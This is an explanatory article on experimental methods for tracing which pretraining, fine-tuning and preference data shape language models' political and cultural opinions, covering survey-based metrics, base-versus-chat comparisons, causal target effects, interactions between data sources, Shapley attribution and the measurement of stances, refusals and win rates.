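# Training experiments that test which data give a language model its political and cultural opinions

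## Opinion skew, the stages of training, and what base-versus-chat comparisons leave open

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models, and people ask them about abortion, immigration and presidents. Their answers to political, moral and cultural questions tend to lean in a recognisable direction. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put questions from American opinion polls to text-davinci-003, a model that OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. The model's answers amounted to an approval rating of more than 99% for President Joe Biden.

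Many people contributed to that figure. Internet users wrote the text OpenAI first trained the model on, crowdworkers gave feedback on its answers, and OpenAI's staff decided what the feedback should reward. The training algorithm may have contributed too, since it can turn a mild preference in the data into near-unanimity in the model's answers. To find out where a lean comes from, some researchers compare a finished chat model with its base model. Others train copies of one model on different data, keep everything else the same, and measure how much the copies' opinions differ.

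### Skew relative to whom

Opinion skew is a systematic difference between the opinions a model expresses and a stated reference, either a population's opinions or a midpoint. "Opinions" here means regularities in the model's answers, whether or not the model holds views. The term is meaningless without a reference, because the same answers can be close to the American average and far from the Jordanian one.

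Researchers can measure skew from a test's midpoint when no survey exists for comparison. Many have reported how far a model lands from the centre of the Political Compass Test, a popular online questionnaire that places respondents on two axes. But that centre depends on which statements the test's makers chose, and it may not match the position of any actual population.

Santurkar and colleagues used people as the reference. They took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center fielded between 2017 and 2021, on subjects from guns to marriage, together with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups within it. The collection goes by the name OpinionQA. To test a model, they showed it a question with lettered options and read off the probability it gave to each letter as the next word. They then dropped the option "Refused", rescaled the rest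 to add up to one, and compared the result with the human distribution:

$$A(D_1, D_2) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1 - \frac{WD(D_1(q), D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

Here Q is the set of questions, N is the number of options, and WD is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how many steps along the answer scale, to turn one distribution into the other. A score of 1 means a perfect match. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-option scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" scores two-thirds, and one that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

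Researchers have since used questions from OpinionQA in training experiments. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept only the questions on which the majorities of two groups disagree. For political party, there were 200 such questions. They then built training data in which chosen proportions of the answers follow each majority. OpinionQA's questions are in English and its respondents live in the United States, so any skew researchers measure with it is relative to Americans.

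### From raw text to chat model

Training starts with *pretraining*, in which the developer has the model predict the next word across a huge quantity of unlabelled text, mostly web pages that people wrote for other purposes. The result is a *base model*, which continues the text it is given. If that text is a question, the model may answer it or add more questions.

In *continued pretraining*, an existing model keeps learning to predict the next word, but on a narrower body of text that the researcher chooses, such as one newspaper's articles or one forum's posts. Models that learn to fill in masked words instead can be trained further in the same way.

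*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) teaches the model to respond to a user by training it on example prompts paired with the answers it should give. People wrote the answers in some widely used collections, such as Open Assistant. In others, such as Alpaca, an earlier language model wrote them, so the answers may reflect that model's leanings.

*Preference tuning* trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a human rater or another model has marked one answer as better. With PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the developer first trains a separate reward model to predict the ratings, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. DPO (direct preference optimisation) fits the language model to the pairs directly, without a reward model. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) uses neither a reward model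 nor a comparison with the starting model. It raises the average log-probability per word of the better answer above that of the worse one by a set margin. *Post-training* consists of SFT and preference tuning or other reinforcement learning, and a *chat model* is a base model that has gone through it.

The penalty for straying matters for opinions. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the ideal end point of training against a reward with such a penalty:

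$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π_base is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward for that answer, and β grows as the penalty weakens. With two possible answers, training multiplies the odds between them by e raised to β times the reward gap. If the model began undecided and the gap is 0.1, the probability of the favoured answer rises to 73% when β is 10 and to 95% when β is 30. A slight majority among raters can therefore become near-unanimity in the model, which is one possible route to a 99% approval rating. The base model's own leaning also still affects the result, because the reward term multiplies π_base.

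Adjusting all the weights of a model takes a lot of computation, and an experiment needs many trained copies. Researchers therefore often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, for example, LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and trains only those two, which contain about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoRA can replace full training at any stage after pretraining. Such a restricted update might not shift opinions the way full training does, so Liu and colleagues trained one of their models both ways to check.

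### The same questions before and after

The easiest way to look for the source of an opinion skew requires no training. The researcher asks a base model and its chat version the same survey questions and attributes the difference in their answers to post-training.

Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of different groups of Americans. The base models were closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's feedback-tuned models were closer to liberals, high earners, graduates and the non-religious. The scores below show how closely each model agreed with Americans of different political ideologies.

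| Respondents | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | 0.780 | 0.782 |

OpenAI's base model, davinci, was about equally close to liberals and conservatives, while text-davinci-003 was clearly closer to liberals. But text-davinci-003 was also further than davinci from every group in the table, including liberals. This is probably largely because it typically gave more than 99% of its probability to a single option, while human groups spread their answers across options. AI21's tuned model shifted less in the same direction, moving away from conservatives while staying as close to liberals as before.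 On religion, however, text-davinci-003 aligned with conservatives.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, extended the comparison to opinion in several countries and, where they could, separated the stages of training. They tested nine models built on Llama 2 and Mistral, two openly available base models. They used the 245 questions from a collection of cross-national surveys that people in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia had all answered, and computed how much closer each model's answers were to the American distribution than to each of the others. Between Llama 2 and its chat version, this difference grew from 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points for Jordan and from 1.4 to 3.1 for China. For Nigeria it reversed, from 2.5 points closer to Nigerian opinion to 3.5 points closer to American. The differences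 for Germany and Australia did not change significantly, and the other chat models showed similar trends.

More recent work of this kind can also examine the training data. In the latest version of *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) used language models to classify samples of OLMo 3's training documents from each stage. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 1.77 to 1 in the main pretraining collection, 6.28 to 1 in the SFT data and 4.46 to 1 in the preference data. The researchers also gave the models 239 statements from European voting advice websites, each in 72 versions, and collected 30 answers per version. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated with the models' stances at r = 0.88. Most base models already showed this pattern, and it persisted through post-training.

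That seems to conflict with the davinci column above, in which the base model hardly favours either side. But the two studies used different models and different measures. Ceron and colleagues measured support against opposition, with zero as the midpoint, whereas Santurkar and colleagues measured distance from groups of Americans, so a model can lean to one side on the first measure and look balanced on the second.

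### What the comparison leaves open

Post-training changes several things at once. Llama 2 Chat and Tülu 2 DPO, two of the models in the study by Ryan and colleagues, share a base model. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat with private data, human ratings and PPO, while Tülu 2 DPO was trained with a public mixture of prompts and answers, ratings by GPT-4, and DPO. If their opinions differ, the cause could be the example answers, the raters, the rated prompts or the algorithm. A checkpoint saved between SFT and preference tuning would help narrow down the cause but not isolate it, and Meta never released such a checkpoint for Llama 2 Chat. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test individual changes to the procedure and leave causal intervention to later work.

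The problem is worse for OpenAI's models, because neither text-davinci-002 nor text-davinci-003 descends from davinci in the way that a before-and-after reading of the table requires. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on code-davinci-002, and text-davinci-003 is an improved version of text-davinci-002.

Getting a base model to answer is also hard. Some of the models that Santurkar and colleagues tested put on average only about 30% of their probability on the lettered options combined. The rescaling hides this, so what looks like a full distribution of opinion may come from under a third of the model's probability. Researchers usually respond by changing the base model's prompt, but then the two models differ in prompt as well as in training. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) adds the word "Response:" for base models only. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which follows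 Llama 3.1 70B through three post-training checkpoints, gives the base model a plain text to complete and the others a three-turn chat.

In *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), Labat and colleagues could not assess base models by survey because the answers varied too much with the wording. Haller, Vamvas and colleagues partly solved this problem in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) by including human answers to other survey questions in the prompt as examples. This made the results stable enough to compare a base model with its tuned version, and they found that tuning can reverse the direction of a bias. Their method doesn't show which part of the tuning caused the reversal.

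Chat models may decline or hedge, which also distorts the difference. In multiple-choice form, though, the base model chose "Refused" more often: davinci put 13.7% of its answer probability on that option, against 2.0% for text-davinci-003 and 1.5% for the human respondents. In free text, a chat model has room to present both sides, and researchers must decide how to classify such an answer. In an example from Bhatia and colleagues, a base model comes out neutral on the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" and the post-trained model supportive of immigration. GPT-4o labelled each answer as support, neutral or oppose. It would most naturally have labelled a base model's off-topic rambling as neutral, along with a chat model's answer that weighed the arguments. Scoring such answers is a problem for every design, including experiments, but it does most harm when one side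 of the comparison hedges and the other rambles.

Developers also often keep their data secret. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that the groups whose opinions are nearest to those of OpenAI's tuned models resemble the crowdworkers OpenAI had described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. The crowdworkers might explain the models' opinions, but the researchers don't draw that conclusion because neither the data nor the workforce behind the commercial models is public.

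A result from Ryan and colleagues supports their caution. The reward model used to train Starling, a chat model built on Mistral, ranked countries much as Americans did in a 2017 Gallup poll (rank correlation 0.93). But Starling's own ranking hardly correlated with the reward model's and closely matched those of the other Mistral models. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the preference tuning included no questions of this sort, so the base model's leanings survived.

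Base-versus-chat comparisons are least able to explain the leanings both models share, because subtracting the base model's answers from the chat model's removes them. Ceron and colleagues go further by examining the pretraining text, but a correlation over eight issues cannot establish that the text produced the stances. The pretraining collections they studied also have very similar political profiles.

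Subtracting a base model's answer probabilities from the chat model's also fails to isolate the effect of the post-training data, because the difference depends on the base model too. If two base models give an answer with 30% and 70% probability, and both receive the same preference training, strong enough to multiply the odds by 2.7, then by the formula above the first ends near 54% and the second near 86%. The same data shift the first model by 24 points and the second by 16.

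In an experiment, researchers train copies of one model on different texts or preference pairs while keeping the algorithm, the amount of training and the questions the same. If the copies' opinions then differ by more than chance variation in training would produce, some difference in the data is responsible. A base-versus-chat comparison, by contrast, is mainly useful for detecting that opinions have shifted.

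## Stating which effect the experiment is to estimate

Suppose a researcher trains one copy of a model on right-leaning news and another on left-leaning news, and the first copy then gives more conservative answers. The gap between the copies is an effect of the data, but it doesn't measure how far the right-leaning articles moved the first copy, because the left-leaning articles may have moved the second just as far the opposite way. Measuring that distance requires a third copy trained on neither. Each version of the training data, together with the models trained on it, is called an *arm*. Before training, the researcher has to choose a *target effect*, the exact contrast between arms that the experiment will estimate.

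Statisticians write such contrasts in terms of potential outcomes. Let Y(d) be the opinion score that a model would get if the researcher trained it on data d, for example the percentage of its answers that support stricter immigration rules. The score also depends on chance, because a random seed sets the order of the training examples and, with LoRA, the initial values of the added weights. One complete training of a model with one seed is a *training run*. The effect of data d₁ compared with data d₀ is the difference in average score over the possible runs:

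$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[Y(d_1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y(d_0)]$$

For a model already in use, one of these averages cannot be measured, because nobody trained the same model on the other data. Unlike a doctor, who cannot return a patient to their condition before treatment, an experimenter can go back to the same starting weights and train again on the other data.

The effect can also depend on the rest of the training. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) defines an effect only for one training recipe, meaning one combination of architecture, remaining data, settings and everything else the developer controls. It cites earlier work in which conclusions about which data to choose reversed when other training settings changed. An effect measured on a small model with a high learning rate is therefore specific to that recipe, and applying it to another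 requires a further assumption.

### Choosing the comparison

The estimated effect of training on right-leaning articles depends on what it is compared with. In an invented example, a model answers 50% of questions in a conservative direction before any extra training, 58% after training on right-leaning articles, 53% after neutral articles and 45% after left-leaning ones. The effect of the right-leaning articles is then 8 percentage points compared with no extra training, 5 compared with neutral articles and 13 compared with left-leaning ones.

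The 8 points include any effect that further training on news has regardless of slant, such as making the model more willing to pick an option. Comparing with neutral text removes that effect, but the experimenter has to decide what counts as neutral. Comparing with opposing text gives the largest gap here, which probably takes the fewest runs to detect, but the 13 points alone don't show how much each side contributed.

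A researcher can also estimate the effect of removing text. In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) define the effect of a whole training stage as the finished model's score minus the score it would have had without that stage. To check their estimates, they retrained models with the stage skipped. Removing a text and adding it can have effects of different sizes. If a thousand websites carry the same opinion, removing one may change nothing, while adding that one site to a corpus without the opinion may change a good deal. Skipping a stage also shortens training, so the two models differ in how long they trained as well as in what they trained on.

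Editing the documents largely avoids this. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) take a model partway through pretraining, rewrite selected documents in the next batch of data, and repeat that stretch of training from the same weights and optimiser state (the training algorithm's record of its past updates). In one case study, they swapped the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions, to test whether such documents give the model its gender stereotypes. They note that a change in behaviour after an edit shows that the edited feature has a causal effect, but not that it is the only cause, so the change does not yet explain the skew of a finished model.

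With a fixed training budget, adding some text means leaving out other text. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained four models from scratch on one trillion tokens (words or parts of words) each. Three of the models got a fifth of their tokens from collections of reasoning problems, and the fourth got none. Comparing those three with the fourth gives the effect of replacing 200 billion tokens of general text with reasoning problems. Adding the problems to the full trillion tokens instead would have kept all the general text, but the three models would have trained for longer.

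The statement should also specify the amount of training text, because effects do not necessarily grow in proportion to it. Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. The probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and it was within the margin of error of its peak after only 9% of the training steps. An effect per thousand examples calculated from that run would therefore vary greatly with the number of examples counted.

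The effect may also depend on when in training the text is added. Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining, so they often add the text later, by continued pretraining or fine-tuning. König and colleagues warn that this can measure a different effect, and give an example from privacy research. Fine-tuning experiments usually repeat the same documents several times, whereas pretraining may use them only once, and the model typically forgets what it saw early on. Such experiments therefore overstate how much private text a pretrained model would leak. Similarly, text that the model saw last and repeatedly might influence its opinions more than the same text would early in pretraining. But adding the text later could also understate the effect of pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites safety research in which behaviours acquired in pretraining were harder to remove by post-training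 than the reverse.

Later training can also bring out an effect that was not visible before. Akter and colleagues pretrained two models that had nearly identical average scores straight after pretraining, 64.09 and 64.07, although the second model's data included an extra set of high-quality problems. After the same fine-tuning, the second model scored 50.95 and the first 46.70, which the researchers call a latent effect of the pretraining data. However, the tests after fine-tuning included harder ones, so the gap may have existed earlier without being detected. The fine-tuning also reused the extra problems, so the second model was trained on them twice, and the scores measure reasoning rather than opinions. Still, a researcher who wants to know how pretraining text affects a chat model should put every arm of the experiment through the same post-training before measuring.

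"The same post-training" has to mean the same procedure. With PPO, a model learns from its own answers, so two arms that start out different will train on different answers even if the prompts, reward model and settings are identical. Any difference that arises this way is part of the effect of the earlier text.

A complete target effect might be the change in the percentage of answers that support stricter immigration rules, averaged over training runs, when a model continues pretraining on right-leaning news instead of neutral news. The description would also specify that the model is Llama 3.1 8B, that it trains on 100 million tokens of news in either case, and that it then goes through the same SFT.

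### When one data source changes the effect of another

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher includes either slice A or slice B of web text in a model's pretraining data, then tunes the model on either preference dataset X or preference dataset Y. Each score is the percentage of answers that support some position, averaged over enough runs that chance no longer matters.

| | Preference set X | Preference set Y | Effect of Y instead of X |
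|---|---|---|---|
| Slice A | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| Slice B | 52 | 72 | 20 |
| Effect of B instead of A | 12 | 22 | |

Replacing slice A with slice B raises the score by 12 points if the model then trains on X, and by 22 if it trains on Y. The *interaction* is the amount by which the effect of one data source depends on the other:

$$(BY - AY) - (BX - AX) = 22 - 12 = 10$$

The preference sets give the same figure, 20 − 10. A researcher who used only set X would report an effect of 12 points and could not know that it nearly doubles under set Y.

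An interaction can appear on one scale but not another. In the earlier example, two base models with the same preference training had an interaction in percentage points but not in odds. The invented table has an interaction on both scales. The model with slice B and set Y scores 72, but without an interaction it would score about 62, whether the researcher added points or multiplied odds.

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, found a pattern like this. They trained two instruction-tuned models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, on each of two feedback datasets, using both DPO and PPO. They asked the eight trained models what a speaker would tell someone about, for example, a disappointing cake. From the answers they estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the speaker wanted to come across as informative rather than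 kind. With PPO, all four models ended near 0.7. With DPO, the Qwen models came close to 1 on both datasets, while the Llama models stayed more balanced. The choice of starting model therefore made a clear difference under DPO but little under PPO.

Their comparison of feedback datasets also estimates a different effect depending on the algorithm. Under PPO, both dataset arms used the same ready-made reward model, so the arms differed in their prompts and example answers but not in the source of their ratings.

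### Dividing a skew into shares

In the invented table, going from slice A and set X to slice B and set Y raises the score by 32 points. If the researcher changes the pretraining slice first, the score rises by 12, then by 20 when the preference set changes, so pretraining accounts for 38% of the total. If the researcher changes the preference set first, the score rises by 10 and then by 22, so pretraining accounts for 69%. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single percentage for pretraining without a rule for handling the interaction.

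Some ways of measuring each source's effect give numbers that do not sum to the total effect. Let A and X now stand for training without the text in question. Adding each source on its own gives effects of 12 and 10, which sum to 22. Removing each source from the fully trained model gives effects of 22 and 20, which sum to 42. The total effect of both sources is 32. Zhang and colleagues define the effect of a training stage by removal, so the effects of several stages need not sum to the whole. To avoid retraining, they add up the estimated effects of single training steps within a stage. This leaves out interactions between steps, and they acknowledge that it may be insufficient when those interactions are large.

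The Shapley rule, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a group's winnings among its members, averages over the possible orders:

$$\text{pretraining: } \tfrac{1}{2}(12 + 22) = 17 \qquad \text{preference data: } \tfrac{1}{2}(10 + 20) = 15$$

These shares do sum to 32, because the rule gives each source half of the interaction. But the equal split is a convention, and no measurement could show that 5 of the 10 extra points come from pretraining.

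The shares also depend on how finely the researcher divides the sources. Suppose that set Y differs from set X in both its prompts and its ratings, and that changing only one of them has no effect with either slice. If the researcher counts prompts and ratings as separate sources, the Shapley share of pretraining falls from 17 points to 15.3, although no score has changed. The shares are harder to interpret when the comparison starts from a different corner of the table. The score rises by only 2 points from slice A with set Y to slice B with set X, but the rule assigns 17 points to pretraining, which is 850% of the change, and −15 to the preference data.

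The practical question often determines which effect to estimate. A developer who has already pretrained on slice B and can replace only the preference data needs to know the 20-point effect, not a share.

Published figures can be mistaken for each stage's share of the final bias. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) reports a "total bias proportion" of 17.8% after pretraining, 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Each increase comes on top of what the earlier stages produced, so any interaction between stages is counted entirely toward the later one. The figures therefore don't show that pretraining supplied about a third of the final bias. In the invented table, the same method gives pretraining 12 points and the preference data 20.

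Studies of where a bias originates can also reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compared seven base models with their chat versions on multiple-choice questions about geopolitical events, and concluded that post-training introduces the bias. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, concluded that pretraining is the main influence on a model's cognitive biases, such as judging a treatment differently when the same odds are given as survival or as mortality. They trained two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination, and measured 32 biases. Tuned models that shared a base model had more similar biases than those that shared instruction data.

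Yet some of Itzhak and colleagues' before-and-after scores would support the other verdict. One bias they measured is letting the believability of a conclusion affect whether a valid argument is accepted. On a scale from −1 to 1, both base models scored close to 0, while the original tuned versions of OLMo and T5 scored −0.32 and 0.50. Tuning therefore made a large difference compared with no tuning, but across the 32 biases, changing the instruction dataset mattered less than changing the base model.

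Whether the base model or the fine-tuning data appears to matter more also depends on which base models and datasets the researchers include. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) mapped 757 fine-tuned models, built from ten base models and ten datasets, by the probabilities they assign to text. The models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by dataset. The result might have been the reverse if the base models had been similar and the datasets had differed sharply.

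### What has to be the same in every arm

The difference in average scores between two arms is the effect of a named feature of the data only if several assumptions hold:

- Every run starts from the same weights. OLMo-7B and T5-11B differ in size and architecture as well as in pretraining text, so a comparison between them cannot isolate the text. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on different corpora instead, but called it costly and unrealistic.
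- The hyperparameters are the same, including the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes over the data.
- The arms contain the same number of tokens. Equal numbers of articles are not enough if one newspaper publishes longer ones.
- Any later training uses the same data and procedure.
- The arms differ only in the feature that the researcher names.

The researcher can secure the first four by fixing them in advance. Assigning seeds to arms at random guards against one arm systematically getting more favorable seeds. Separate runs also do not affect one another. Within a single run, as König and colleagues point out, training on one document changes the weights with which the model processes the next, so researchers who treat documents as independent units need a further assumption.

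Random assignment decides which run trains on which corpus, but it doesn't make the corpora differ only in political slant. A right-leaning newspaper may also report more crime than a left-leaning one, quote different people, use shorter sentences and come from a different country. However many runs the researcher adds, the experiment estimates the effect of training on one newspaper's text instead of the other's, which may or may not be due to political slant.

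*Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) shows the difficulty in an artificial setting, where simple automata generate the training text. Researchers who select texts with some property also select for automata that tend to produce it, and those automata may differ in other ways. Imposing the property on the text regardless of which automaton generates it removes that link. Researchers who collect articles by slant have the same problem, because they also select for the newspapers that tend to publish that slant. Rewriting articles to reverse their slant is closer to imposing the property, but it may also change their tone or length. A matched control is an arm whose text resembles the text of interest in topic, date, length or language but lacks the feature under test. It removes only the differences that the researcher thought to match.

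## Measuring a shift in opinion and its uncertainty

A target effect is a difference in scores between arms, so researchers have to turn each model's answers into numbers. They usually give the model a political questionnaire, ask it survey questions that people have also answered, classify its free text by stance, or have a judge compare its answers with another model's.

All four methods produce errors. An error that affects every arm equally does little harm, because it cancels out when the arms are compared. Errors that change with training are more serious, because a model that has learned to refuse less or agree more can get a different score without leaning further to either side.

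### Questionnaires and survey questions

The Political Compass Test has 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Respondents choose between "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test's website then scores them from −10 to 10 on two scales, an economic one from left to right and a social one from libertarian to authoritarian. The test is easy to run, and many earlier studies used it. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends using it by citing earlier work in which models leaned the same way on several questionnaires.

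The website does not publish its scoring rule, but *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) recovered it by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting a formula to the scores. The economic score depends on 18 statements and the social score on 43, but an economic statement carries more than twice the weight of a social one. By the paper's figures, a model that answered at random would typically land about 2 points from zero on the economic axis and 1.2 on the social axis.

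Small changes in wording can also change the scores. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 the test with ten versions of the opening question. It scored −1.5 on the economic axis and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when asked to "state" its opinion. That gap is larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. Across the ten versions, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements.

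Newer models are still sensitive to such changes. Debevc and colleagues tested eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 combinations of language, instructions, option order and other features, and the language alone often shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points. But averages are more stable than single answers. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026), language models voted on real parliamentary motions. Rewording the prompt changed some of the smaller models' votes, but the overall pattern of agreement with the parties stayed the same. An experimenter should therefore test every arm with the same set of wordings and average the results across them.

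The order of the options needs the same treatment. A model that always picked the first option would score 4.36 points from the centre on the social axis, regardless of the statements. Debevc and colleagues reverse the order of the options, the labels attached to them, or both, and average over the four arrangements, so such a model scores at the centre. A central score can therefore reflect moderate answers, strong answers that cancel out, or answers unrelated to the statements. For the smallest version of Gemma 3, with one billion parameters, exactly half of the answers pointed in the libertarian-left direction, as expected by chance, compared with about 70% for the 27-billion version.

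This matters for training experiments, which often use small models. If the starting model leans left and training on right-leaning text damages its ability to follow questions, its score will move toward the centre, which will look like a shift to the right. Testing general ability in every arm helps rule this out. Bhatia and colleagues ran standard knowledge and reasoning tests on their fine-tuned models and found no decline.

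Survey questions also force a choice, but they come with real people's answers, so a researcher can tell whether training moved a model toward a particular population. A model can match the population's average more closely and still be wrong about the groups within it. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models on Mexican survey answers, then had them answer other survey questions as people of different ages, education levels and so on. Agreement with the Mexican average rose by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1, but a combined score that also covers how the groups differ from one another fell by 0.010.

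The researcher must also choose whether to read the probabilities of the answer options or sample written answers. Reading the probabilities avoids sampling noise. A move from 45% to 55% also appears as a small change, whereas a score based only on the most likely option would flip. If the model reasons before answering, the researcher can read the probabilities after the reasoning, as Liu and colleagues did.

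### Free text and side-by-side judgments

Few people ask a chatbot to pick one of four options. Röttger and colleagues (2024) also had GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B respond to the same statements in free text, for example as a blog post that takes a clear stance. On about a third of the statements, the models mostly agreed in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed in free text, and the reverse never happened.

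Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built a larger test, *IssueBench*, from logs of real conversations. They collected requests for writing help and replaced the subject of each with a placeholder, which gave 3,916 templates such as "write a blog about". They combined these with 212 political issues, each in a neutral, positive and negative wording. Their experiments used 1,000 of the templates, with five responses to each prompt. Llama 3.1 70B then sorted the responses into six classes: only for, mostly for, neutral or ambivalent, mostly against, only against, and refusal. The score for an issue is the share of responses for it minus the share against it, and ranges from −1 to 1.

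Averaging over so many templates makes the scores steady. Models of different sizes from the same family had almost identical distributions of stances, which would be unlikely if the measurement were noisy. But with 1,000 templates per issue and five responses to each template, an experiment with 20 issues and ten trained models requires a million responses. Bhatia and colleagues used a smaller set of 550 questions on 11 topics, with five answers to each question.

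A judge can also compare two models' answers to the same prompt and choose the one more favourable to a party or government. The *win rate* is the share of prompts on which the judge chooses the trained model's answer, so 50% means no difference. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to judge answers to 144 prompts about China. They compared each further-trained version of Llama 2 with a version that had received only instruction tuning.

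Side-by-side judgments can pick up differences in tone that a classifier would miss because both answers fall in the same class. But a win rate measures how often one answer is more favourable, not by how much. A model whose answers are slightly more favourable on every prompt scores 100%, the same as one whose answers are far more favourable. The judge may also tend to pick whichever answer comes first, so the experimenter should show it each pair in both orders.

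| Instrument | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Political questionnaire | Cheap and comparable with earlier studies | Wording, option order and readiness to agree all affect the score |
| Survey questions | Known human answers to compare with | Forced choice; a good average can hide errors about groups |
| Free text classified by stance | Close to real use; can record neutral answers and refusals | Expensive; depends on the classifier |
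| Side-by-side judgment | Sensitive to small differences | Does not measure the size of a difference |

### Getting a base model to answer

A base model still only predicts text after continued pretraining, so none of these instruments works on it directly. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, adapted the Political Compass Test to two kinds of base model. They gave RoBERTa, which fills in masked words, a statement followed by "I ___ with this statement". From its ten most likely words, they added up the probabilities of words like "agree" and "endorse", and did the same for words like "disagree" and "oppose". They recorded strong agreement if the first total exceeded the second by more than 0.3.

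They chose that cut-off by trial and error. A tiny change in probability can move an answer across it, while a larger change elsewhere on the scale may have no effect. Comparing the arms' totals directly avoids this problem.

GPT-2 continues text from left to right, so Feng and colleagues had it complete a prompt ending in "Your response:" and used another model to detect whether the completion agreed with the statement. They generated completions with ten random seeds, discarded those on which the detector had low confidence, and averaged the rest. A completion can fail to address the statement. For example, when given the statement that mothers' first duty is to be homemakers, GPT-2 wrote that women entrepreneurs are very diverse and would not hire a white man to make the best technology they can. If training on political news makes a model stay on the subject, fewer of its completions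 will be discarded, and the averages for different arms will cover different mixes of statements. The experimenter should therefore report the share discarded in each arm.

Alternatively, researchers can apply the same SFT to every arm before the test. Waight and colleagues fine-tuned all their models on one set of English instructions, which gave them readable answers to compare. The test then measures the effect that remains after SFT, which the instruction data may reduce. Bhatia and colleagues found that SFT on WildChat makes a model's answers on immigration much more neutral, which would leave less room for the arms to differ. Repeating the test with other instruction data shows how much the estimate depends on that data. Waight and colleagues did this with a Chinese translation of their instructions.

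### Refusals, neutral answers and agreement

In an invented example, a researcher classifies a model's answers about a carbon tax before and after further training.

| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the tax | 40% | 54% |
| Opposes the tax | 20% | 27% |
| Neutral | 25% | 14% |
| Refuses to answer | 15% | 5% |

Support rises by 14 points, and support minus opposition rises from 20 to 27. The model takes a side more often than before, but two-thirds of the answers that take a side still support the tax. Publishing only the support figure would make this look like a shift in opinion, so the results should include all four shares.

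Neutral answers and refusals need separate classes because they are different behaviours. In a 2024 study, Röttger and colleagues examined 100 responses in which models had not chosen an option. The models argued for both sides in 63% of these responses and for one side in 22%, and refused to respond in only 6%. Forcing a choice hides these differences. The two GPT-3.5 versions chose an option for at most one of the 62 statements when the prompt did not require a choice, and for at least 80% when it did.

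Refusals can distort win rates too. If one model refuses to discuss a government and the other criticises it, the judge may well pick the refusal as more favourable. A model that had only learned to refuse would then appear to have become supportive. The experimenter can check for this by calculating the win rate with and without the prompts that led to refusals.

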